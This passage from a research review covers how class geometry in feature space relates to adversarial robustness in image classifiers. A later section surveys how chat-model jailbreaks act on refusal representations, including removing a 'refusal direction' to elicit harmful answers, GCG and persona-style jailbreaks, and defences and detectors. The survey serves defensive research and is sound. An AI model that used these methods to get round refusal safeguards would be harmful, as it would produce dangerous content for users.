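for every pair of classes, and set the results beside a table of how often a 20-step PGD attack turned each class into each other class. Both showed the same two blocks, one of animals and one of vehicles. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found a similar pattern of confusions on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, another ten-class collection.

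Bai and colleagues compared the two tables by eye and did not report a correlation coefficient. The two-block pattern is coarse, and anyone who knows the classes could have predicted it without looking inside the network. A harder test would be whether the distances predict which other animal the network mistakes an attacked cat image for.

The strongest evidence about which classes are vulnerable comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) in *DAFA*. They trained one robust network to distinguish cats from four other kinds of animal, and another to distinguish cats from four kinds of vehicle. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. Both networks used the same cat images, so the vulnerability of those images must depend partly on the other classes.

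Lee and colleagues also paired birds with deer, horses and trucks, in order of their distance from birds in a TRADES network, and trained a new network on each pair. The further the other class was from birds, the more accurately the new network classified birds, with or without an attack. In TRADES networks trained on all ten classes, a class's robust accuracy correlated with its average distance from the other classes but not with the variance within the class. This suggests that separation matters more than compactness, though the correlations cover only ten classes.

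They support the result with a simple model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud. In every coordinate, one class has mean η and the other −αη, so half the distance between them is $(1+\alpha)\eta/2$. For the best linear classifier, an attack with budget ε has the same effect as reducing this to

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)\eta}{2}-\varepsilon.$$

Moving the classes apart in input space therefore reduces the error under attack. In feature space, however, the amount to subtract would be the attack's reach λ, which can grow along with the separation.

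Their training method, DAFA, shows that it helps to know which classes compete. It gives a hard class more weight in the loss and a larger attack budget during training, and takes both mainly from easier classes that resemble it. On CIFAR-10, this raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 21.31% to 30.53%, while average robust accuracy fell only from 49.80% to 49.05%. However, DAFA measures similarity by the probability the network assigns to each wrong class, so its success doesn't depend on distances in feature space.

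None of these experiments separates the effect of the distance between two classes in feature space from that of the similarity of their images. Su and colleagues' fully collapsed networks could be used to separate the two, because these networks space the class means of the training images almost equally. If attacks on those images still change the prediction from cat to dog more often than from cat to truck, the distances between the means cannot be the reason.

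## Predicting which networks are robust

The logit margin can rank images by robustness within one network, but it does not show which of two networks is more robust. A score that did so would help people choose between networks, especially if it needed only clean images, because strong attacks are slow to run and weak ones make networks look more robust than they are. If feature geometry explains robustness, networks whose classes form tight, well-separated clusters should resist attacks better.

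Several studies have looked for such a score, but some consider robustness to adversarial attacks and others robustness to natural corruption or distribution shift. *Natural corruption* is damage such as blur, noise or fog that is not designed to fool the network. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the training images and those the network is later used on, including entirely new classes. A score that predicts robustness to one of these may not predict robustness to the others. An attacker's chosen changes can do far more damage than random changes of the same size.

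### Cluster tightness on an unseen class

Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki (2019), in *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, studied how a network treats a class it has never seen. They reasoned that a network with good features should describe all giant pandas in the same way, for example as part bear and part zebra. On CIFAR-10, they left one class out of training, showed the trained network images of that class, and recorded its output probabilities for the other nine. They then repeated this with each of the other classes left out. Their score is

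$$\mathrm{DBM}=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|z_j-G\|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $z_j$ is the list of probabilities for image $j$ and $G$ is the mean of these lists over all $n$ images. A lower score means a tighter cluster, though in the network's output and not in its penultimate layer.

They calculated the score for 12 undefended classifiers, eight of them for CIFAR-10, and correlated it with the average perturbation size for each of five attacks. All 60 correlations were negative, so tighter clusters went with larger perturbations, as the geometric explanation predicts. But the correlations ranged from −0.02 to −0.76, and only 11 had a p-value below 0.05. The p-values are also consistent with samples of ten, so each correlation seems to compare the ten unseen classes for a single network design. If so, the correlations don't show that designs with tighter clusters are harder to attack. The study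 also didn't include a test on held-out networks.

A second score measured how closely the probabilities for an unseen class matched those of a network that had trained on it. Its correlations were stronger, between 0.78 and 0.96 for DeepFool in seven of the eight CIFAR-10 designs. A lower score is meant to be better, so these positive correlations mean that classes with better scores were easier to attack. Kotyan and colleagues count this as a link between representation quality and attacks, but they had set out to find the opposite relationship.

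They also calculated the scores for networks with five defences. In a WideResNet, the tightness score was 0.58 without a defence. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give less extreme probabilities, lowered it to 0.42. Feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels, lowered it to 0.54, and spatial smoothing, which blends neighbouring pixels, lowered it to 0.55. Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of binary digits, raised it to 0.66. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images made little difference in most designs. They concluded that defences make networks more robust by improving their representations, but they attacked only the undefended networks.

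These defences have a poor record. He et al. bypassed feature squeezing and spatial smoothing in 2017 with attacks that took them into account, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke thermometer encoding in 2018. Label smoothing had the largest effect on the WideResNet's score, but it would shrink the distances between output probabilities even if the features were no better arranged. A network that gave every class the same probability for every image would have a perfect score of zero. Low confidence may also explain why LeNet, a small, old design, had the second-tightest clusters on CIFAR-10.

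### How far attacked images move

Ismalej and colleagues measured the movement that cluster tightness leaves out. If $h_i$ is the representation of clean image $i$ and $h_i'$ that of its attacked version, their *normalised displacement* is

$$d_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i\|h_i-h_i'\|_2}{\operatorname{median}_{i,j}\|h_i-h_j\|_2}.$$

The denominator cancels any rescaling of the features. For their main results, they first reduced the penultimate-layer vectors to three coordinates with a method designed to preserve which points are neighbours.

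Of the 48 digit classifiers, 45 were adversarially trained, three for each combination of three training attacks and five budgets. The ℓ∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy to the attack they were trained on. But at the three largest budgets, their representations moved further than those of any other adversarially trained group, averaged over all three attacks. At the largest budget, their representations moved by 0.233 of the typical distance, and only 30% of the attacked images still had their clean version among their ten nearest neighbours.

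The formulas for the attacks show why the ℓ∞-trained networks had the easier test. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. FGSM adds $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which changes nearly every pixel by the full ε. The attack that Ismalej and colleagues call ℓ∞ adds $\varepsilon\,g/\|g\|_\infty$, which changes the pixel with the largest gradient by ε and the others by less. At 8/255, the average Euclidean size of the change was 0.67 for FGSM and 0.16 for the ℓ∞ attack. The undefended network also lost about a quarter as much accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack as under FGSM. The ℓ∞-trained networks had therefore also trained on much smaller perturbations than FGSM produces.

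The conflict disappears when every network is tested with the same attack, and not only for FGSM at the largest budget. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network loses at the second-largest budget (16/255 for FGSM and the ℓ∞ attack), and its average movement under FGSM relative to the undefended network's.

| Trained on | Lost to its own attack | Lost to FGSM | Lost to ℓ2 attack | Lost to ℓ∞ attack | Movement under FGSM |
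|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | – | 59.7 | 46.4 | 12.7 | 100% |
| FGSM | 18.6 | 18.6 | 23.9 | 4.1 | 53% |
| ℓ2 attack | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 5.0 | 62% |
| ℓ∞ attack | 8.9 | 37.8 | 32.0 | 8.9 | 74% |

The ℓ∞-trained networks look best in the first column of results but are the worst of the defended groups in every other column. Under FGSM, ranking by accuracy lost gives the same order as ranking by movement. Unequal attack strength seems to explain most, and perhaps all, of the apparent conflict.

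Movement is still only a rough guide to how much accuracy a network will lose. Under FGSM attacks at the largest budget, ℓ∞ training achieved 55% of the reduction in movement that FGSM training did, but only 25% of the reduction in accuracy loss. This is expected because movement doesn't measure whether a feature vector moved towards a decision boundary or how far away that boundary was.

How far an attack moves a network's representations is of little use for predicting robustness, even though no defended network's representations moved further than the undefended network's. Measuring this displacement requires attacking the network, and one can then count its errors directly. The study does not report a correlation between displacement and robustness across networks, or any predictions for new ones. Its 48 networks also share one design, 1,000 training images and single-step attacks, so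 they vary much less than their number suggests.

### Clusters and corrupted images

A score that needs only clean images would come closer to a real prediction. In *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models*, Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) tried several such scores on 12 networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, ten convolutional networks and two transformers. They mainly studied natural corruption, using ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They defined robustness as accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. It ranged from 0.36 for AlexNet to 0.71 for the transformer DeiT-S.

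They began with a direct measure of how much the classes overlap,

$$\Delta=(\mu_{\text{intra}}+\sigma_{\text{intra}})-(\mu_{\text{inter}}+\sigma_{\text{inter}}),$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between images of the same class ("intra") or of different classes ("inter"). This predicted robustness poorly. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation between networks that a straight-line fit accounts for, was at most 0.29 for any strength of corruption. Ho and colleagues concluded that these distances are not informative enough.

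The formula may be partly responsible, because rescaling a network's features changes Δ and the formula doesn't correct for scale. The 12 networks' feature vectors had between 192 and 4,096 entries. The ratio of the two kinds of distance would have been a fairer test of separation.

The score they proposed instead ignores the labels while grouping the images. An algorithm called k-means divides the feature vectors into clusters $S_k$ around a fixed number of centres. The *purity* of the result is

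$$\frac1N\sum_k\max_{\ell}|S_k\cap\ell|,$$

where $N$ is the number of images and ℓ runs over the true classes. If one cluster contains four ships and a truck, and another contains three trucks and two ships, the purity is (4 + 3)/10 = 0.7. Ho and colleagues divided purity by clean accuracy, to measure how well the features cluster relative to how well the network classifies. Their best version also multiplies by the purity from a second algorithm, which groups images by pairwise distances and doesn't fix the number of clusters.

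Their published accuracies also allow a check that they did not report, namely how well clean accuracy alone predicts the same outcome.

| Predictor | $R^2$ for robustness to corruption |
|---|---|
| Class overlap Δ | 0.27 |
| Clean accuracy | 0.71 |
| Purity from k-means | 0.83 |
| Combined purity | 0.87 |
| Combined purity and clean accuracy together | 0.90 |

Clean accuracy could therefore account for most of what the purity score predicts, but the score seems to add something. However, 12 networks is a small sample, and several belong to the same family, such as VGG11 and VGG16. Ho and colleagues also compared many scores on these 12 networks and did not test the best one on others.

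The combined score predicted robustness to adversarial attacks less well. At intermediate budgets, $R^2$ reached 0.66 for DeepFool and 0.44 for FGSM. None of the networks had a defence, and as the budget grew, their accuracy fell very low and the correlation weakened. At best, the score shows which undefended networks fail at slightly larger budgets than others.

### Predicting performance on new classes

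More compact classes in a network's feature space can predict worse performance on new classes. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, using up to 96 combinations of optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and random seed for each design. All the networks classified 88% to 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The researchers then froze each network and trained a new final layer on its features for images from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. This layer's accuracy on unattacked images measures how well the features transfer to other classes.

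Their markers come from a version of manifold capacity, the measure of separability that Dapello and colleagues used. In this version the capacity is

$$\alpha=\frac{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}{D}.$$

Here $D$ is the effective number of dimensions that each class's cloud occupies, and $R$ is the cloud's effective radius relative to the distance of its centre. The *utility* Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a class shrinks without becoming easier to separate. Shrinking every class to a point would push Ψ towards zero.

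Networks with higher-dimensional clouds and higher utility on CIFAR-10 did better on new classes, even though this formula implies that clouds with fewer dimensions are easier to separate. These two markers predicted performance on new classes more consistently than clean accuracy or a measure of neural collapse did. Chou and colleagues suggest that networks with very compressed classes have specialised in too few features. This resembles Wei and colleagues' explanation of robust overfitting, in which a network stops using features that several classes share.

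The markers were less predictive for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where clean accuracy was the best predictor. Adding Ho and colleagues' purity score to clean accuracy had seemed to improve predictions of the effects of corruption. The studies used different scores, datasets and ranges of networks, so they do not directly contradict each other, but neither result can be assumed to hold elsewhere.

Chou and colleagues tested their markers on new networks. They took 20 ImageNet designs from a public library, each with an older and a newer set of trained weights. For 14 designs, both markers clearly favoured the same set, and the researchers predicted that this set would do better on each of nine other datasets. Of these 126 predictions, 92 (73%) were correct. Choosing the newer weights, which always had higher clean accuracy, was right in only 37% of comparisons across all 20 designs.

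This is a proper held-out test, but clean accuracy is a weak baseline. The markers pointed to the older weights for 13 of the 14 designs, and always picking the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons. The markers were right in only seven more, all from a single WideResNet. The newer weights came from different training recipes, so the markers may reflect the recipe rather than a more general quality of the features.

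### Snapshots of one network

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, also studied shift and corruption, but compared snapshots of the same network at different stages of training. In each class, they linked two images if each was among the other's nearest neighbours in feature space, with stronger links between closer images. They then computed two scores for the resulting graph $G$:

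$$\tau(G)=\log\det{}^{*}(L),\qquad \kappa(u,v)=1-\frac{W_1(\mu_u,\mu_v)}{d(u,v)}.$$

The normalised Laplacian $L$ is a matrix that describes the links, and the asterisk means that the determinant leaves out zero eigenvalues. The *torsion* score τ tends to be high when there are many alternative routes between images. The *curvature* κ compares the neighbours of two linked images $u$ and $v$, and is high when the neighbourhoods overlap. $W_1$ is the average distance $u$'s neighbours would have to move to match $v$'s, and $d$ is the distance between the two images.

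For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between score and accuracy on a newly collected set of similar photographs was −0.88 for torsion and +0.68 for curvature. Two simpler measures that don't use a graph had slightly stronger correlations than torsion. The correlation was −0.91 for the average length of the feature vectors and +0.93 for a measure of how unevenly the vectors spread over different directions.

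Any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy if accuracy is also rising. Hazratian and Zia used torsion to choose a snapshot and got epoch 199, which was the best, with 89.75% accuracy on the new photographs. Choosing the last snapshot would have given the same result. Using curvature gave epoch 60, with 71.25%, and combining the two measures gave epoch 160, with 86.25%. Their comparison with other scores omits the obvious baselines, clean accuracy and epoch number.

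As a control, Hazratian and Zia also shuffled the labels or features before building the graphs. The correlations collapsed or reversed, so the scores depend on how the classes are arranged. The control does not separate the effect of that arrangement from the effect of longer training. They recommend the combined score only for ranking snapshots within one training run, not for comparing unrelated networks.

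### What a fair test needs

Researchers studying *generalization measures* have faced the same problem on a larger scale. These measures are quantities, such as the size of a network's weights, that are supposed to predict how much worse the network will do on new images than on its training images. Jiang and colleagues published a large comparison of them in 2019, and *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to adversarial training.

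Kim and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings that included the architecture, training method, batch size and use of extra data. They attacked each network with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 and calculated the *robust generalization gap*, the error under attack on test images minus the error under attack on training images. They used Kendall's τ to correlate this gap with measures of weight size, margin, smoothness, gradient size and the flatness of the loss. None of these measures describes how classes cluster in feature space, but clustering scores could be tested in the same way.

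No measure predicted the gap reliably in every setting. The local Lipschitz constant, for example, had an overall τ of −0.23, so steeper networks tended to have *smaller* gaps. This can happen because an ordinary network fails under attack on both its training and test images, which leaves it with almost no gap and no robustness. A measure could therefore have a high τ for the gap and a low τ for robust accuracy, or the reverse.

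Mixing different kinds of networks can create a correlation that does not exist within any of them, or hide one that does. Suppose a separation score gives these results for four networks:

| Network | Training | Separation score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | 1 | 2% |
| B | Ordinary | 2 | 0% |
| C | Adversarial | 5 | 50% |
| D | Adversarial | 6 | 46% |

Across all four networks, τ is (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33, so more separation seems to go with more robustness. Within each training method, τ is −1, a reversal called *Simpson's paradox*. The score distinguishes networks that had adversarial training from those that didn't, but it ranks networks trained in the same way in the wrong order.

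Jiang and colleagues' method calculates τ for each group of networks that differ in only one setting, then averages the results. Kim and colleagues found that these averages hid wide variation. When only the number of attack steps in training changed, from one to ten, the Lipschitz measure had an average τ of −0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.88. They therefore also held one setting fixed and ranked all the networks that shared it. A measure called boundary thickness had an overall τ of −0.02 but correlated strongly with the gap among networks trained with standard adversarial training. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the image was the most consistent measure across such groups. Kim and colleagues also checked their findings on more than 100 networks from RobustBench.

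A measure that predicts well on average may still be useless for the particular network design or dataset someone cares about. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, which builds on Jiang and colleagues' study, argues for judging a measure by how well it works across different conditions.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, propose checking a score by making a small change to training that barely affects performance and seeing whether the score changes. Many scores fail this check. One is the path norm, which combines the weights along every route through the network. For a ResNet-50 trained on small pictures of clothing, the path norm was about 100,000 with one optimiser and near 0.1 with another at the same learning rate. Reducing the second optimiser's learning rate to a tenth raised the path norm above 100,000. The test error was on a similar scale in all three cases.

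Zhang and Louis also found that a measure can be too stable. One that many researchers consider among the most reliable gave nearly identical values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although the network made far more errors on CIFAR-10.

A fair test of whether feature geometry predicts adversarial robustness would need many networks, trained by different methods and all evaluated with the same attack, at least as strong as AutoAttack. Rescaling the features should not change the geometric score. The score would have to improve on predictions based on clean accuracy and training method, and it would have to do this on networks that were not used to choose it, preferably including some whose training methods were also new.

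Such a test should also include the clustering defences that failed under AutoAttack. A score that favours tight, well-separated clusters of clean features would probably rank the Max-Mahalanobis networks near the top, although their robust accuracy is close to zero. To rank them correctly, the score would also need to measure how far small changes to an image can move its features.

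## Requests and refusals in the representation space of language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway, for example by presenting the request as part of a role-play. Researchers often explain jailbreaks the same way they explain attacks on images. On this account, harmful and harmless requests lie in different regions of the model's activation space, and a jailbreak moves a harmful request towards the harmless ones.

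### What takes the place of classes and budgets

An image has a true class and a label that the network gives it. Similarly, a request is harmful or harmless, and the model refuses it or complies. A jailbreak succeeds when the model complies with a harmful request. Refusing a harmless one is called *over-refusal*. Models usually refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones, so when activations form two clusters, researchers need to check whether the clusters differ in the harmfulness of the requests or in the model's response.

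The final layer of a language model scores possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has no scores for refusing and complying, so no single flat boundary separates them, and the feature margin has no exact equivalent.

Attacks on language models usually have no budget ε either. An attacker can translate a prompt, encode it or surround it with pages of fiction, as long as it still makes the harmful request. Without a limit on the change to the input, there is no fixed reach λ to compare with the distance between the classes. Researchers instead report the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which a particular attack gets a harmful answer. As with robust accuracy, a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is.

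A transformer has one activation vector for every token at every layer, so a researcher has to choose a token and a layer. Most studies use the last token of the input, because attention lets it draw on everything before it. In a chat model, a few template tokens follow the user's text to mark the end of the request, so "the last token" can mean the last token of the request or of the template.

### The refusal direction

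Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}},\qquad \hat r=\frac{r}{\|r\|}.$$

The product $\hat r\cdot x$ gives the position of an activation $x$ along this direction. Subtracting that component removes the direction from the activation:

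$$x'=x-(\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r.$$

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and we have two harmful requests and two harmless ones. The harmful requests have mean activation (4, 2) and the harmless ones have mean activation (1, −2), so $r$ = (3, 4) and $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Request | Activation | Position along the direction | Activation after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (6, 3) | 6.0 | (2.40, −1.80) |
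| Harmful B | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.80, −0.60) |
| Harmless C | (2, −3) | −1.2 | (2.72, −2.04) |
| Harmless D | (0, −1) | −0.8 | (0.48, −0.36) |

After removal, every request is at position 0 and both means are at (1.6, −1.2). The means always coincide, because they differed only in the removed direction. If we instead add $r$ to request C, it moves to position 3.8, between the two harmful requests.

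Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate direction for each layer and template token, then chose the one that best controlled refusal on separate instructions without otherwise changing the model's behaviour much. Removing this direction at every layer and token made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

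This is causal evidence, but a single direction may not fully account for refusal. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) but only 22.6% with it. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several distinct refusal directions in three chat models. It describes them as different combinations of a shared structure, which would explain why steering the model with any of them has a similar effect.

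Removing a direction changes the model's internal computation, so it does not show that a prompt could have the same effect. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) examined successful jailbreaks of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The jailbreaks came from three automated methods (GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN) and a set of human-written templates. For each method, the researchers measured the average shift in activations from the original request to the jailbreak. The shifts pointed against the refusal direction far more than chance would predict.

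They then reset the position along this direction to its average for the original harmful requests, which was enough to stop nearly all the attacks. But adding the direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so the result doesn't show that the jailbreaks worked only by suppressing the signal along it.

### Recognising harm or refusing more

A *safety prompt* is a set of instructions that tell a model to avoid harmful answers. It could work by helping the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or by making it more likely to refuse in general. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested which explanation was right. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate pairs of harmful and harmless questions with the same verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a bridge. After removing unclear pairs,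 they kept 100 questions of each kind, with similar lengths. They gave these to eight chat models of about seven billion parameters, either without a safety prompt or with one of three.

The researchers took the top layer's activation at the last input token and used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot it along the two directions of greatest variation. Without a safety prompt, a straight line already separated most harmful questions from harmless ones, and adding a safety prompt did not noticeably improve the separation. The prompt moved the activations for both kinds of question in similar directions, usually towards the region where the model refused more often.

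If a safety prompt moves all requests towards refusal, some harmless ones will cross the boundary too, and the models' responses fit this account. With the standard Llama-2 safety prompt, OpenChat-3.5's compliance with harmful questions fell from 67% to 12%. The same prompt raised Llama-2-chat's refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

The claim that safety prompts do not improve recognition rests on how the plots look. A small improvement could lie in a direction that PCA left out, although Zheng and colleagues looked at some other components too. The evidence that the refusal direction matters is stronger, because they used it to build a defence. They replaced the words of the safety prompt with vectors, which they trained to move harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. Training that started from the Llama-2 safety prompt reduced compliance on AdvBench,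 a standard set of harmful requests, from 10.3% to 1.4%.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used mistakes made by Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B to separate harmfulness from refusal. For each model, they computed the mean activation for harmful requests that it refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then used cosine similarity to check which mean was closer to the activations for harmful requests that the model had accepted, and which was closer to those for harmless requests that it had refused.

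At the last token of the request, the requests the model handled wrongly mostly grouped with others of the same harmfulness, while at the last token of the template they grouped with requests that had received the same response. Su and colleagues' attacked images show a similar pattern across layers, grouping partly by true class in the early layers and by the network's label in the last. The cosine comparison uses all the dimensions, unlike a judgement made from a plot, but it gives only average positions.

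To test for a causal effect, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Shifting activations along a harmfulness direction, computed at the end of the request, tended to change the answer to "Yes", while shifting them along the refusal direction still produced "No".

Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact, which complicates Yu and colleagues' view that attacks make harmful requests look benign. *JBShield* (2025) similarly finds that models still detect toxic content in jailbreak prompts, and attributes the shift from refusal to compliance mainly to a separate "jailbreak concept" that the prompts introduce.

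### Training against changes to activations

Searching for a new jailbreak at every training step is slow. *Latent adversarial training* instead changes the model's internal activations directly. It searches for the change, within a set size, that most encourages a harmful answer, and trains the model to refuse anyway. This restores a limit on the size of the attack, but the limit applies to changes in the activations rather than the prompt.

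*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. One had only its original safety training, one had further training with changes to the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), and one had latent adversarial training with changes at layer 4. The researchers paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which activations differed within pairs. If every pair differed in the same direction, the first component would account for 100% of the variation. The researchers also removed each model's own refusal direction, computed at layer 14, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

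| Training | First component | Second component | Still refused after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Changes to embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over more. Their two-dimensional plots had seemed to support that expectation, because harmful and harmless requests looked less separate. But in the decomposition, two components accounted for about 74% of the variation instead of 54%. The trained model also kept slightly fewer refusals than the original, although the confidence intervals overlap. The refusal direction taken from the trained model was the most effective one to remove in all three models.

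A defence can resist jailbreak prompts but still fail when the refusal direction is removed. Yu and colleagues tested a Llama-3-8B model that other researchers had trained with latent adversarial training. The training reduced the success rate of GCG jailbreak prompts from 27.1% to 9.1%, but it reduced the success rate of removing the refusal direction only from 53.3% to 45.0%.

Yu and colleagues train the model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is sometimes removed. They recompute the direction every four steps because it changes during training. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced attack success rates to 10.4% for removing the direction, to 13.3% for GCG and from 29.9% to 11.5% for PAIR. Training on the same refusals without removing the direction left GCG's success rate at 28.3%. As with images, training under a simulated attack helped more than training on additional correct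 answers. Many of the GCG prompts that still worked made the model reply in another language or in slang, which the instructions used to compute the direction did not do.

Why should refusal depend on so few directions in the first place? Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and linked the concentration to refusals that all begin in much the same way. More varied openings can raise the *stable rank* of the changes that training makes to the activations:

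$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. The stable rank is 1 if everything lies along one direction, and higher if the variation is more spread out. Labunets found that varied openings can also make refusal harder to remove.

Abbas and colleagues' results follow the same order. If their percentages are shares of the squared singular values, as is usual, the stable rank is about 2.3 for the model trained on changed embeddings, 2.0 for the original and just under 1.9 after latent adversarial training. The models with higher stable ranks kept more of their refusals. This pattern suggests that a more concentrated representation of refusal can be easier to disable, though three versions of one model are not much evidence.

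### Do jailbreak prompts share a region?

If jailbreak prompts clustered together in activation space, a detector could look for them there. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared jailbreak prompts with benign ones in eight models, including versions of GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. At each layer, they reduced the activations to 20 numbers per prompt and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifiers separated the two kinds of prompt well, even in early layers. A two-dimensional plot also showed distinct clusters, but it is weaker evidence than the classifiers' scores because it used t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbours together and can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

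It is less clear what the classifiers detected. Three of the eight models were base models without safety training, so the trace cannot depend on a learned tendency to refuse. Many of the jailbreaks were instructions to adopt a persona or ignore the model's rules, and a classifier could recognise that style without representing harm. The prompts did not include jailbreaks from automated searches such as GCG.

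Kadali and Papalexakis also used the trace to defend a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety mechanisms. Skipping the layers that most strongly indicated a jailbreak blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and the model still answered 94 of 100 benign prompts normally. They counted a jailbreak as blocked if the reply was truncated or incoherent, and the results do not include how many of the 100 jailbreaks worked without the defence.

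Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted Llama-3.1-8B's representations of seven families of jailbreak along the first three principal components. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with benign prompts, including harmless questions that sound dangerous. These results need not contradict the previous study, because prompts that overlap in three dimensions may be separable in the thousands that the plot leaves out, and a classifier can recognise several regions as jailbreaks. Dang and colleagues caution that the plots do not establish whether the families share a direction.

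They also tested whether a score based on how widely attention spreads over the prompt could separate plain harmful requests from school mathematics problems. In nine models, it did so with an AUROC close to 1 at the best layers. The harmful requests were not jailbreaks, however, and they differ from mathematics problems in many ways besides being harmful.

Their tests of existing defences give some behavioural evidence that the families differ. On Llama-3.1-8B, a defence called CAST, which steers activations along a precomputed direction, stopped every prompt of one role-play attack but none of the requests written in cipher. Dang and colleagues therefore designed a defence without a fixed direction. If a layer receives $h$ and would normally output $h+u$, their method outputs

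$$h+\omega u,\qquad -1\le\omega\le1.$$

The factor ω falls when attention becomes more spread out than it was while the model processed the prompt. Averaged over the seven attacks, the defence raised the share of jailbreaks stopped from 38% to 97%. It also lowered over-refusal from 5.6% to 1.4%. The researchers later compared activations with the refusal direction and found that GCG prompts had moved towards it on average and harmless prompts away from it. The defence thus changed the geometry as expected, although it was not designed to do so. The researchers leave attacks that adapt to the defence for future work.

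### Signals that survive a jailbreak

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for signs of harm that remain when a jailbreak succeeds. They computed the refusal direction at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and layer 14 of Llama-2-7B, then traced it back to individual attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. They compared harmful requests that the model refused with successful jailbreaks of the same requests. About 10,000 attacks yielded only 176 qualifying pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

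Jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal in some attention heads, mostly in early layers, and strengthened it in others, mostly in middle layers. Suppressing eight of the weakened heads made Llama-3 answer 95% and Llama-2 answer 82% of the harmful requests they had refused. Suppressing about 20 random heads made them answer only 4% and 10%. A jailbreak can therefore succeed by disabling a small part of the refusal mechanism, though real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

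In the middle layers, the signal's average size under attack was 72% of its normal value for harmful requests in Llama-3 and 56% in Llama-2. These averages ignore the sign, so they also count activity that pushes against refusal. A detector built by Yin and colleagues provides more convincing evidence. They selected the activations that best distinguished plain harmful requests from benign ones and used them, without further training, to classify prompts from ten datasets, some of which contained jailbreaks.

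The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over the harmful and benign classes. With Llama-3-8B, the detector scored 0.89 on average, compared with 0.80 for the model's own refusals and 0.88 for WildGuard, a model trained to detect harmful content. With Llama-2-7B, the detector scored 0.75. On one set of attacks with Gemma-2B, it scored 0.98, compared with 0.27 for the model's refusals. The method did not use jailbreaks to select the activations, so it is harder to attribute these results to the style of jailbreak prompts.

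### Detectors and informed attackers

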